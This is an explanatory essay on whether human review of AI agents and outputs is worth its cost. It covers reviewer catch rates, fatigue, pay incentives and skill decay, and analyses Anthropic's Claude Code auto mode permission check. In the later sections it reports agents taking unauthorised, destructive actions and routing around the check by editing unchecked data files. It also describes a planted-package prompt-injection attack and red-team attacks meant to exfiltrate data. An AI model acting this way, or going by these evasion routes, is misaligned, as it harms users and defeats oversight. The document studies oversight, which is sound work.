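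A reviewer who knows nothing beyond what the AI was given can still be useful, because the AI may have failed to use that information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the evidence. The paper estimated that an independent reader of the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. An AI model made these judgements and nobody reran the agents to test them, so the 74% is closer to an upper limit than to a catch rate.

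### Giving people the last word over a better AI

In most experiments on people and AI, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. This is close to review, since the person can accept or override the answer. Comparing the score of the person's final decisions with the AI's own score shows whether the person helped.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the human alone when the human was better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

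Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer scored 69%, which was still below the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, and people who saw the AI's answer scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This would explain why the popular argument works as a rule of thumb even when the reviewer isn't redoing the whole task, but it is a hypothesis, and there are very large differences between experiments behind the averages.

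The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but later experiments have found the same loss with other systems. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a lie-detection model was right 90% of the time, while people guided by its judgements were right 76% of the time. If the people and the model judged the same cases, the people must have overturned at least 15% of the model's correct judgements, even if they fixed none of its mistakes. With f that high, review would do harm unless the AI were wrong in more than about 13% of cases, even if the reviewer caught every error.

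Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, finds a similar loss in the figures from an unpublished experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 recruiters assessed job applicants. With an AI that was 85% accurate, the recruiters were right about 74% of the time, hardly better than the 72% without AI, so they performed almost like reviewers who impose their own answer. Collins doubts that the experiment's headline comparison, between recruiters with better and worse AI, would replicate, but the drop from 85% to 74% does not depend on it.

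People can also defer to the AI when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an attempt to send people only the cases where they might help, which were 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI had got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right. On those it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Selecting these cases was sensible, but showing people the AI's answers made their errors less independent of the AI's.

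People may be able to do better than these experiments suggest. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that in only 10 did any participants learn whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the range of uncertainty includes zero.

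Berger and colleagues acknowledge that something else about those studies may explain the difference, since none of the experiments varied the feedback itself. If feedback is what matters, the result is mildly bad news for reviewers of AI agents, who may not learn for months, if ever, that they approved a bad change.

An AI and a human reviewer together can even do worse than either would alone. The earlier reviewer, who catches half of all errors and spoils 2% of correct actions, produced a final error rate of about 2.5% when checking an AI with a 1% error rate. If the same person would have got only 2% wrong by doing the task carefully from the start, either one working alone would make fewer errors than the two together.

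*Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about economic value. It simulates tasks of varying complexity done by a machine alone, a human alone, or both together, and challenges the assumption that adding human oversight is a safe compromise. In complex tasks, the combination could be the best policy, but only when human and machine improved each other's work. Otherwise it could be the worst of the three, because the gain in performance did not cover the extra cost. Simulations cannot show how often this happens in real organisations, but they do show that the value of keeping a human in the loop "to be safe" still depends on d and f.

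### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has some of the most careful experiments, and the results are mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a large language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Most of that advantage disappeared when physicians made the diagnoses with the model's help. But they were consulting a chatbot rather than reviewing a finished diagnosis, so some of the loss may come from how they used it and not from wrongly overruling it.

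*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which physicians received a model's advice. Standard advice raised their accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The format of the advice had a large effect, which suggests that the same doctors using the same AI can get quite different results depending on how its advice is presented.

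The people AI has clearly helped were usually inexperienced. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model found the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. These results show that AI can help weak diagnosticians. Advocates of human review sometimes cite such results as proof that people and AI work best together, but to support review, an experiment has to show that the person improved on the AI's answers.

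The best medical evidence for that comes from pooling human and AI diagnoses. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed humans and AI models were more accurate than humans alone or AI alone. Adding a human to a group of AI models helped because humans and AI make systematically different errors. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgements.

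This is the earlier disagreement example, with real doctors. It supports asking a doctor for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's, and then combining the two. It gives little support to showing a doctor the AI's diagnosis with an "approve" button, because the doctor's opinion is then no longer independent. The better procedure takes more work, because the doctor has to do the whole task.

### Checking what an agent has done

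Reviewing an agent is harder in one respect than reviewing a diagnosis, because the reviewer may face a long record of searches, clicks and edits, any of which could contain the mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this kind of review, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm, using the browsing agent that priced the aquarium passes.

In the first study, people worked with the agent and could correct it as it went. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three of the six people noticed. They found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

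The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the designs were tested on different tasks, which may have varied in difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible plan is poor evidence of a correct result, because the agent can follow it and still misread a price.

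For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the original. Half of the answers people checked were wrong. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a study. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. People did find errors faster with the new interface. Their confidence also rose, and it rose most among those who had accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

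In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

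In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory step, so laziness does not explain most of these misses. But much of that checking could not have revealed the defect. In one task, adding up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would show this. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. People produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at it but did not see what it meant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the study and also concludes that generic checks left people confident and wrong.

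The 39% catch rate is specific to the defects chosen, since success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also short exercises with little at stake, as one participant pointed out. The differences between people are more informative. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. That fits the idea that a reviewer has to know the task well enough to guess where it might go wrong. The people who gain most from an agent, because they could not do the work themselves, may therefore be the least able to check its work.

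People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. More of their checks in the second round led them to recognise the defect, though they did not check more often. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single success is enough to make a reviewer less alert, and an agent that is nearly always right produces many successes in a row.

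## What happens to human reviewers when the AI is almost always right?

In the break-even formula, the catch rate, d, is fixed. In practice, d tends to fall as the AI improves, because reviewers who rarely encounter errors look less carefully, gain less by looking carefully, and get less practice at the work they are judging.

A review can stop being worth its cost when the reviewer catches fewer errors. In the earlier example, the AI errs once in 1,000 actions and the reviewer catches half of the errors, so reviewing an action that could lose $10,000 saves $2.80 more than it costs. If the reviewer catches only 5% of errors, the same review costs $1.70 more than it saves. At that catch rate, reviewing an action that could lose $1 million still passes the break-even test, saving $47.80 more than it costs, but it prevents only $50 of the $1,000 expected loss.

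### Attention

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, beginning in 2005, which found that even trained airport screeners miss rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect in people who label data for AI systems. In one of its studies, people missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. A good AI's error rate may be far below 10%.

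Adding reviewers usually helped, but not in that condition. If each of three independent reviewers misses 60% of errors, a majority vote misses about 65%. Letting any one of the three stop an action would cut misses to about 22% but cause more false alarms.

The labellers also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, seemingly because they needed more evidence before objecting. This lowers the false alarm rate f as well as the catch rate d, which isn't always bad. When a spoiled action costs as much as an error, review can help at lower error rates if f/d falls. For example, if a reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 25% and their false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, they catch fewer bad actions but are safer to use on a reliable AI. When a false alarm costs $20 and a missed error costs $1 million, however, becoming more reluctant to object is the wrong response.

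Approval fatigue has a different cause, the number of requests, and can set in even when many of them are wrong. A good agent usually produces both effects because it makes many requests and few errors. In a trial by Anthropic, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute approval fatigue partly to the way routine decisions encourage fast, habitual thinking. People do not easily switch back to slow analysis when a request deserves it.

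If reviewers' attention runs out, asking them for more approvals could let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. A program scored each action's risk, and those above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but after that its chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

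When the reviewer received all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64% of actions. The 42% includes dangerous actions the reviewer never saw. With a reviewer who stays fresh for 50 reviews, the best share to send was 72%, which let 22% through instead of 39%.

The paper makes clear that these figures follow from a fatigue curve Turan assumed, not one fitted to real people. About two thirds of the actions were dangerous, so the simulation is about tiredness, not rare errors. The result also depends on the order of the reviews. Even the most tired reviewer in the simulation catches 20% of dangerous actions, so an extra request at the end of the queue could only help. The harm comes from safe actions that arrive early and use up the reviewer's best attention. People reviewing finished work can avoid this by starting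 with the riskiest items, but they can't do that when an agent is waiting for permission to continue.

### Incentives

Even a well-rested reviewer may have little reason to try. Reviewing takes effort, and if the AI is almost always right, the reviewer's results look almost as good without that effort. The pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant therefore rises as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm might respond by delaying its use of the AI, running it unsupervised, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already found in a model that an organisation might invest less in an AI's reliability when it needs human effort.

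*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, the reviewer sees the AI's output and chooses a level of effort, e, between 0 and 1, which the employer can't observe. More effort makes the reviewer more likely to correct a wrong output but is also more tiring. The employer can base pay only on whether the final outputs are correct.

In their simplest case, a reviewer who makes effort e corrects an error with probability e, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2. Suppose that the employer pays a reward R for each correct output. The reviewer then expects to gain:

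R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

Effort raises expected pay only through the term Rpe, because it matters only when the AI is wrong. The reviewer's best choice is e = Rp, so an employer who wants e = 0.5 must set R = 0.5/p.

The table gives this reward at three error rates. Its last two columns show how much an error must cost the employer before this effort is worth paying for.

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct output | Break-even loss if the employer could observe effort | Break-even loss if pay depends on accuracy |
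|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2.5 | about 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 25 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 250 | about 1 million |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who approves everything unread collects an average of 499.5 units per output. Working at e = 0.5 adds 0.25 units, for effort that costs the reviewer 0.125. An employer who could observe the effort would need to cover only that 0.125, but one who pays for accuracy must also pay for all the outputs the AI would have got right anyway. Under accuracy-based pay, a tenfold fall in the error rate raises the break-even loss about a hundredfold, compared with tenfold under the simple rule.

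The 1/p pattern holds for any payment that is linear in accuracy. If reviewers don't mind risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to sustain a given minimum of effort. Yin and colleagues also proved that no other payment based on accuracy escapes the problem entirely, including bonuses for a high overall score, rewards for agreeing with other reviewers, and random spot checks. Spot checks fail because a randomly chosen output from a reliable AI is probably correct whether or not anyone read it.

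The general theorem guarantees only that the payment grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, or faster if reviewers dislike risk. That logarithm only triples as the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, so a clever bonus scheme might cost much less than a flat reward.

The model also rules out fines, since pay can't go below zero. In the simple case, a fine of 500 units for each missed error would produce the same effort at a 0.1% error rate. The reviewer would pay it about once in 2,000 outputs, or 0.25 units per output on average. But the fine is 4,000 times the cost of the effort spent on each output, and few people would take a job on those terms. The threat of dismissal or a malpractice suit works a little like such a fine, but only for errors that somebody later discovers.

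Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. With probability ρ, the employer replaces the AI's output with one it knows to be wrong, and pays a bonus b if the reviewer corrects it. The reviewer can't tell which outputs contain planted errors, so the only way to earn the bonus is to check them all. In the simple case, the best effort, e, for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk is ρb. If the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays a bonus of 10 units, the reviewer chooses e = 0.5, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 units per output. The AI's error rate, p, no longer matters because the reward for effort now depends on how often the employer plants an error.

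Seeding 5% of outputs would also raise the number of errors that a reviewer meets from one in 1,000 to about 51, which ought to counteract the prevalence effect. (An employer can use the same planted errors to measure the catch rate.)

The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted error without doing the check. Invented errors may look unlike the AI's own mistakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people caught in the past. These look natural, but any that came from an older AI may be easier to spot than the current AI's mistakes. Yin and colleagues report saving roughly 70% to 80% of the labelling budget, but they tested the scheme only on existing survey and protein data and assumed that reviewers behave as their model predicts, so the results don't show how real people would respond. Planting errors is also harder with AI agents, because a planted command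 must do nothing if the reviewer approves it.

People may also hand over too much work in the first place. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, give it to an AI unchecked, or give it to the AI and check the result. With the model's default values, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI only 65%. For a worker who is poor at checking and needs 2 units of effort to do the task, handing it over unchecked is worth 3.1 units and doing it is worth 2.5. The institution suffers more from a failure and bears less of the effort, so it is better off when this worker does the task, which is worth 6.9 units to it, compared with 4.9 if the task is handed over unchecked.

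This worker knows exactly how often the AI fails and isn't lazy or biased. The switch is also sudden, with the worker doing every task by hand when the effort per task is just below 1.4 units and handing over every task unchecked when it is just above. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so a better AI gives the worker less reason to check. A better AI can still make a good checker more valuable to the institution, so the same AI may improve one employee's work and worsen another's.

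### Skill

A reviewer who wants to catch errors also has to be able to recognise them, and that ability may depend on practice that a reliable AI takes away. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, modelled a firm whose workers perform below the AI's level but must take over when it fails. The firm decides what share of the work to route through a worker, whether by hands-on work or by close review. Skill erodes when the AI does the work alone, and grows when an engaged worker has to deal with a failure. The share of work that keeps skill constant is:

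γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. As failures become rarer, the share of the work a worker has to be engaged in rises. Bauer (2026) calls this the reliability paradox in *The Institutional Window*. With values from one of the paper's numerical examples (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), the required share is 63% if the AI fails 35% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time and 98% if it fails 1% of the time.

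In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave involves them less as it expects fewer AI failures, because it will seldom need them to take over. Competition for staff can counter this, since workers prefer jobs that build their skills.

The paradox is weaker the more people learn from checking correct outputs. If they learn nothing from it, Bauer estimates that radiologists using an AI that fails 10% of the time would have to stay engaged in 92% of cases to keep their skill. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the figure drops to 67%. The paradox disappears only if the two teach equally. Nobody seems to have measured this well, and Bauer calls it the most valuable quantity in the model to estimate directly.

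*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simulation where people practise only when the AI is unavailable. Taking the AI away a quarter of the time raised long-run human ability from 0.127 to 0.346 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Singh and colleagues cite two studies that offer some direct evidence that skills decline. In an experiment, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library became worse at reading and debugging code unaided. In the other study, after experienced doctors had routinely used AI during colonoscopies, their detection rate for precancerous growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study was observational, and Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the decline. Neither study measured how well people review an AI's work.

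Losing a skill does the most harm when the AI still needs human help. If the AI never failed, nobody would need the skill it had eroded. Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay* identifies the danger as AI that is generally reliable but inconsistent.

The recruiter experiment that Collins criticised also tested whether people learn more from a worse AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua asked each recruiter to judge 44 job applicants on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data from people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could mark the recruiters' answers. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had one that they knew was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, which were for practice, but not on the remaining 32.

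Recruiters with the AI that was 75% accurate spent longer on each application, put in more effort and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. They also improved as they learned to work with it. These effects came mostly from more experienced recruiters.

The evidence for an effect on accuracy is much weaker. By Collins's reading, recruiters chose correctly 75.4% of the time with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one, and a clear difference appeared only on a measure that included their confidence. Recruiters also read a more favorable description of the better AI in their instructions, so its accuracy may not explain the difference. Collins is more inclined to believe the findings on time and effort. Recruiters with the better AI still overruled it often enough to do harm, so "asleep at the wheel" doesn't quite describe them. The recruiters worked for only about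 an hour, so the experiment can't show what happens to skill over months or years.

### Cut the reviews or help the reviewers?

If people rarely catch rare errors, one response is to stop paying them to look. Collins draws this conclusion from the recruiter experiment, arguing that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like that one. This is persuasive where a firm can tolerate the remaining errors, but a low catch rate does not make those errors less harmful. A firm that drops a nearly useless review of $1 million actions saves the reviewer's time but does not reduce the risk, which it must still accept or reduce in some other way, such as by limiting the AI's authority.

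The argument for cutting review also holds only if the firm can't cheaply improve the catch rate. At an error rate of one in 1,000, raising that rate from 5% to 50% makes the review of a $1 million action worth about $498 instead of $48, and the difference would pay for many bonuses and breaks for reviewers. The firm must also be able to manage without skilled people when the AI fails, because people may get less practice when there is less review.

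Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so developers and employers should redesign the work around what human attention can do. They propose, for example, that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and that agents present related actions in one batch. Employers would rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the task without AI. They would also stop rewarding reviewers for volume. Missing a planted error could trigger a break or retraining.

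Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident, oversimplified summaries that make errors even harder to notice. The risk is plausible, though their argument for it is theoretical.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They also consider the objection that better-aligned AI will make vigilant review unnecessary. They answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that some failures are unavoidable in a system flexible enough to serve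 people with conflicting needs. This last point shows that errors will continue, but not that they will be frequent or serious enough to justify a reviewer.

Redesign is the better choice only if it raises the catch rate. If reviewers miss errors because they are tired or have no reason to try, then breaks, smaller workloads and bonuses could help a lot. If they don't know what to look for, paying more attention may help little. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people did extra checks, but these often could not have revealed the defect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned interface that made people faster and more confident but did not raise the share of wrong answers they caught. Mitchell and colleagues support their proposals with research on automation and human judgement, but do not test whether the proposals raise the catch rate for an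 agent that errs once in 1,000 actions. The proposals also take time, which raises c.

The two responses conflict less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and want agents to act without approval within set bounds, so that people are asked only about decisions that need human judgement. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because reviewers then know where to look. An organisation could drop most routine approvals and spend part of the time saved on reviewing the rest carefully. Reviewers would be less fatigued, and errors would make up a larger share of the actions they review. But they would still have to do some of the routine work themselves to stay skilled at it, even though the AI could do it better.

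## What has been found where human approval was cut back?

Claude Code is a useful test case because Anthropic cut back human approval and published figures on how much the human reviewers had been catching. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, opened it to all users in July, and began making it the default on 14 August. By October it was extending the change to most of its other Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan.

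Anthropic explains that in auto mode, actions that only read files go through unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder, since the programmer can inspect and undo those later. Shell commands, web requests and anything outside the folder go to a second AI model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one stopped. The system then tells the agent why an action was blocked, and the agent usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the human.

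The human approval that auto mode replaced was not very demanding. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, although people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Without an automated check, many of these people would probably have let commands run unchecked.

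### One dangerous command per tester

To compare the two kinds of review, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

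The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Its catch rate also stayed flat however long the session lasted, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5%. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved and that testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

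| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding human review to the automated check would have stopped 943 commands in total and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. The count is small, but it suggests that the commands auto mode allowed were also harder than average for people to recognise.

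Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous command once in 1,000 prompts, reading a prompt costs 20 cents of a programmer's time, and false alarms cost nothing. With no other check in place, the break-even rule implies that a reviewer like these testers is worth having if a dangerous command would cost more than about $1,500. Behind auto mode, the same reviewer is worth having only if the command would cost more than about $35,000. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, but a good automated check leaves the reviewer very little to catch.

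Losing a customer database could easily cost more than $35,000, so the calculation doesn't rule out human review of commands that could delete one. But a reviewer who stops 6 of the 116 remaining dangers gives a database little protection. An organisation that wants a second check on such commands would do better to pay for a slow, careful one.

The trial has several limits. Anthropic makes the product, designed the study and presumably had a say in which commands counted as clearly dangerous. It does not report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the 89% depends heavily on which ones. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published no false alarm rate for either side. In an earlier evaluation, it found that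 auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. A false alarm of this kind usually leads to one retry.

The largest limit is that the testers represent typical reviewers, not attentive ones. In the same earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". In most of the misses it examined, the automated check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A programmer who reviewed that action attentively would know they had not agreed to it.

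### Flagged sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to share it. The model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

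This comes closer to measuring an outcome than the trial does, but it is weaker evidence about cause because users chose their own mode. If careful users kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if human review worked better.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Manual mode would then have 63 seriously harmful sessions and auto mode 72, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its much lower percentage. Nothing suggests that the flags were distributed this way, but the comparison can't rule it out. It does show that people in manual mode let many seriously harmful actions through, either by approving them or by having told Claude Code not to ask.

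For a harder test, Anthropic worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, including attempts to send private data elsewhere, and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the check. Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, adding attacks Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

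The combined figure slightly overstates the new version's performance because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to make the improvements. On the unseen attacks alone, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns against expecting a 7% miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

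The exercise does show an advantage of automated checks over human reviewers. Anthropic halved a large class of misses in a short time, and every user got the improvement at once. No training course could improve all human reviewers that quickly. The disadvantage is that the check has the same blind spots for every user, so an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them.

The programmer Simon Willison (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the trial still got through. Willison wanted more independent confirmation that the check resists malicious instructions, and described an attack that might defeat it. In this attack, a software package tells the agent to download some files before running its tests, and the download tool steals the user's data, though each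 command looks routine. Willison would rather limit agents' access to data and tools that could do harm than rely on any reviewer to spot the problem.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

The most critical evidence about auto mode comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that the version available in April 2026 let through 81% of unsafe actions (uncertainty range about 74% to 87%).

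The researchers wrote 128 requests of the kind that engineers give to agents, such as cancelling an old computing job or restarting a faulty service. The wording of each request fully determined the correct answer. For instance, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only the user's own jobs with that ticket number. The researchers placed similar targets around the correct ones, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name. They then ran Claude Code on every request in an isolated environment and examined the 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected something the user had not authorised. Auto mode stopped 27 of those 142 and allowed the other 115.

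Of auto mode's 115 misses, 51 were actions it never checked. When the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a file, it often edited the data file that listed the jobs or files, and auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check. This gap is real, but the test made it unusually wide by keeping the lists inside the project folder. Even among the actions it did check, auto mode missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%).

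The check was stricter when the request concerned live systems than when it concerned low-risk ones. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. It stopped 11 more unsafe actions but blocked 10 more safe ones. Over whole tasks, the agent did what the user wanted without touching anything off limits 32.8% of the time with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no check.

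Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to fall on the boundary of what the user had authorised, while Anthropic collected its cases from ordinary work. They used one AI model, ran each request once and had another AI judge the actions, although a person who rechecked 50 of the judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic has also changed the check since April. So the 81% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in practice, but it is good evidence that a single catch rate can't describe how well a reviewer works, because the same check can catch most dangers of one kind and few of another.

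The dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial looked dangerous to anyone who read them. But a command to cancel a colleague's job looks like any other cancellation, and it is wrong only because of who owns the job. Auto mode can't check who owns it because it doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, whereas the user may already know. A human reviewer could add most to an automated one in cases like this, but neither study measured how often a human would catch them.

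### A better reviewer or a more reliable agent?

Anthropic's trial shows that one reviewer did better than another, not that Claude Code had become reliable enough to need no reviewer. Because Anthropic planted the dangerous commands, the trial did not measure how often the agent proposes such commands itself. In terms of the break-even formula, the automated check has a higher catch rate than the typical user and costs almost nothing per action. That would be a good reason to adopt it whatever the agent's error rate, and an even better one if the agent were unreliable.

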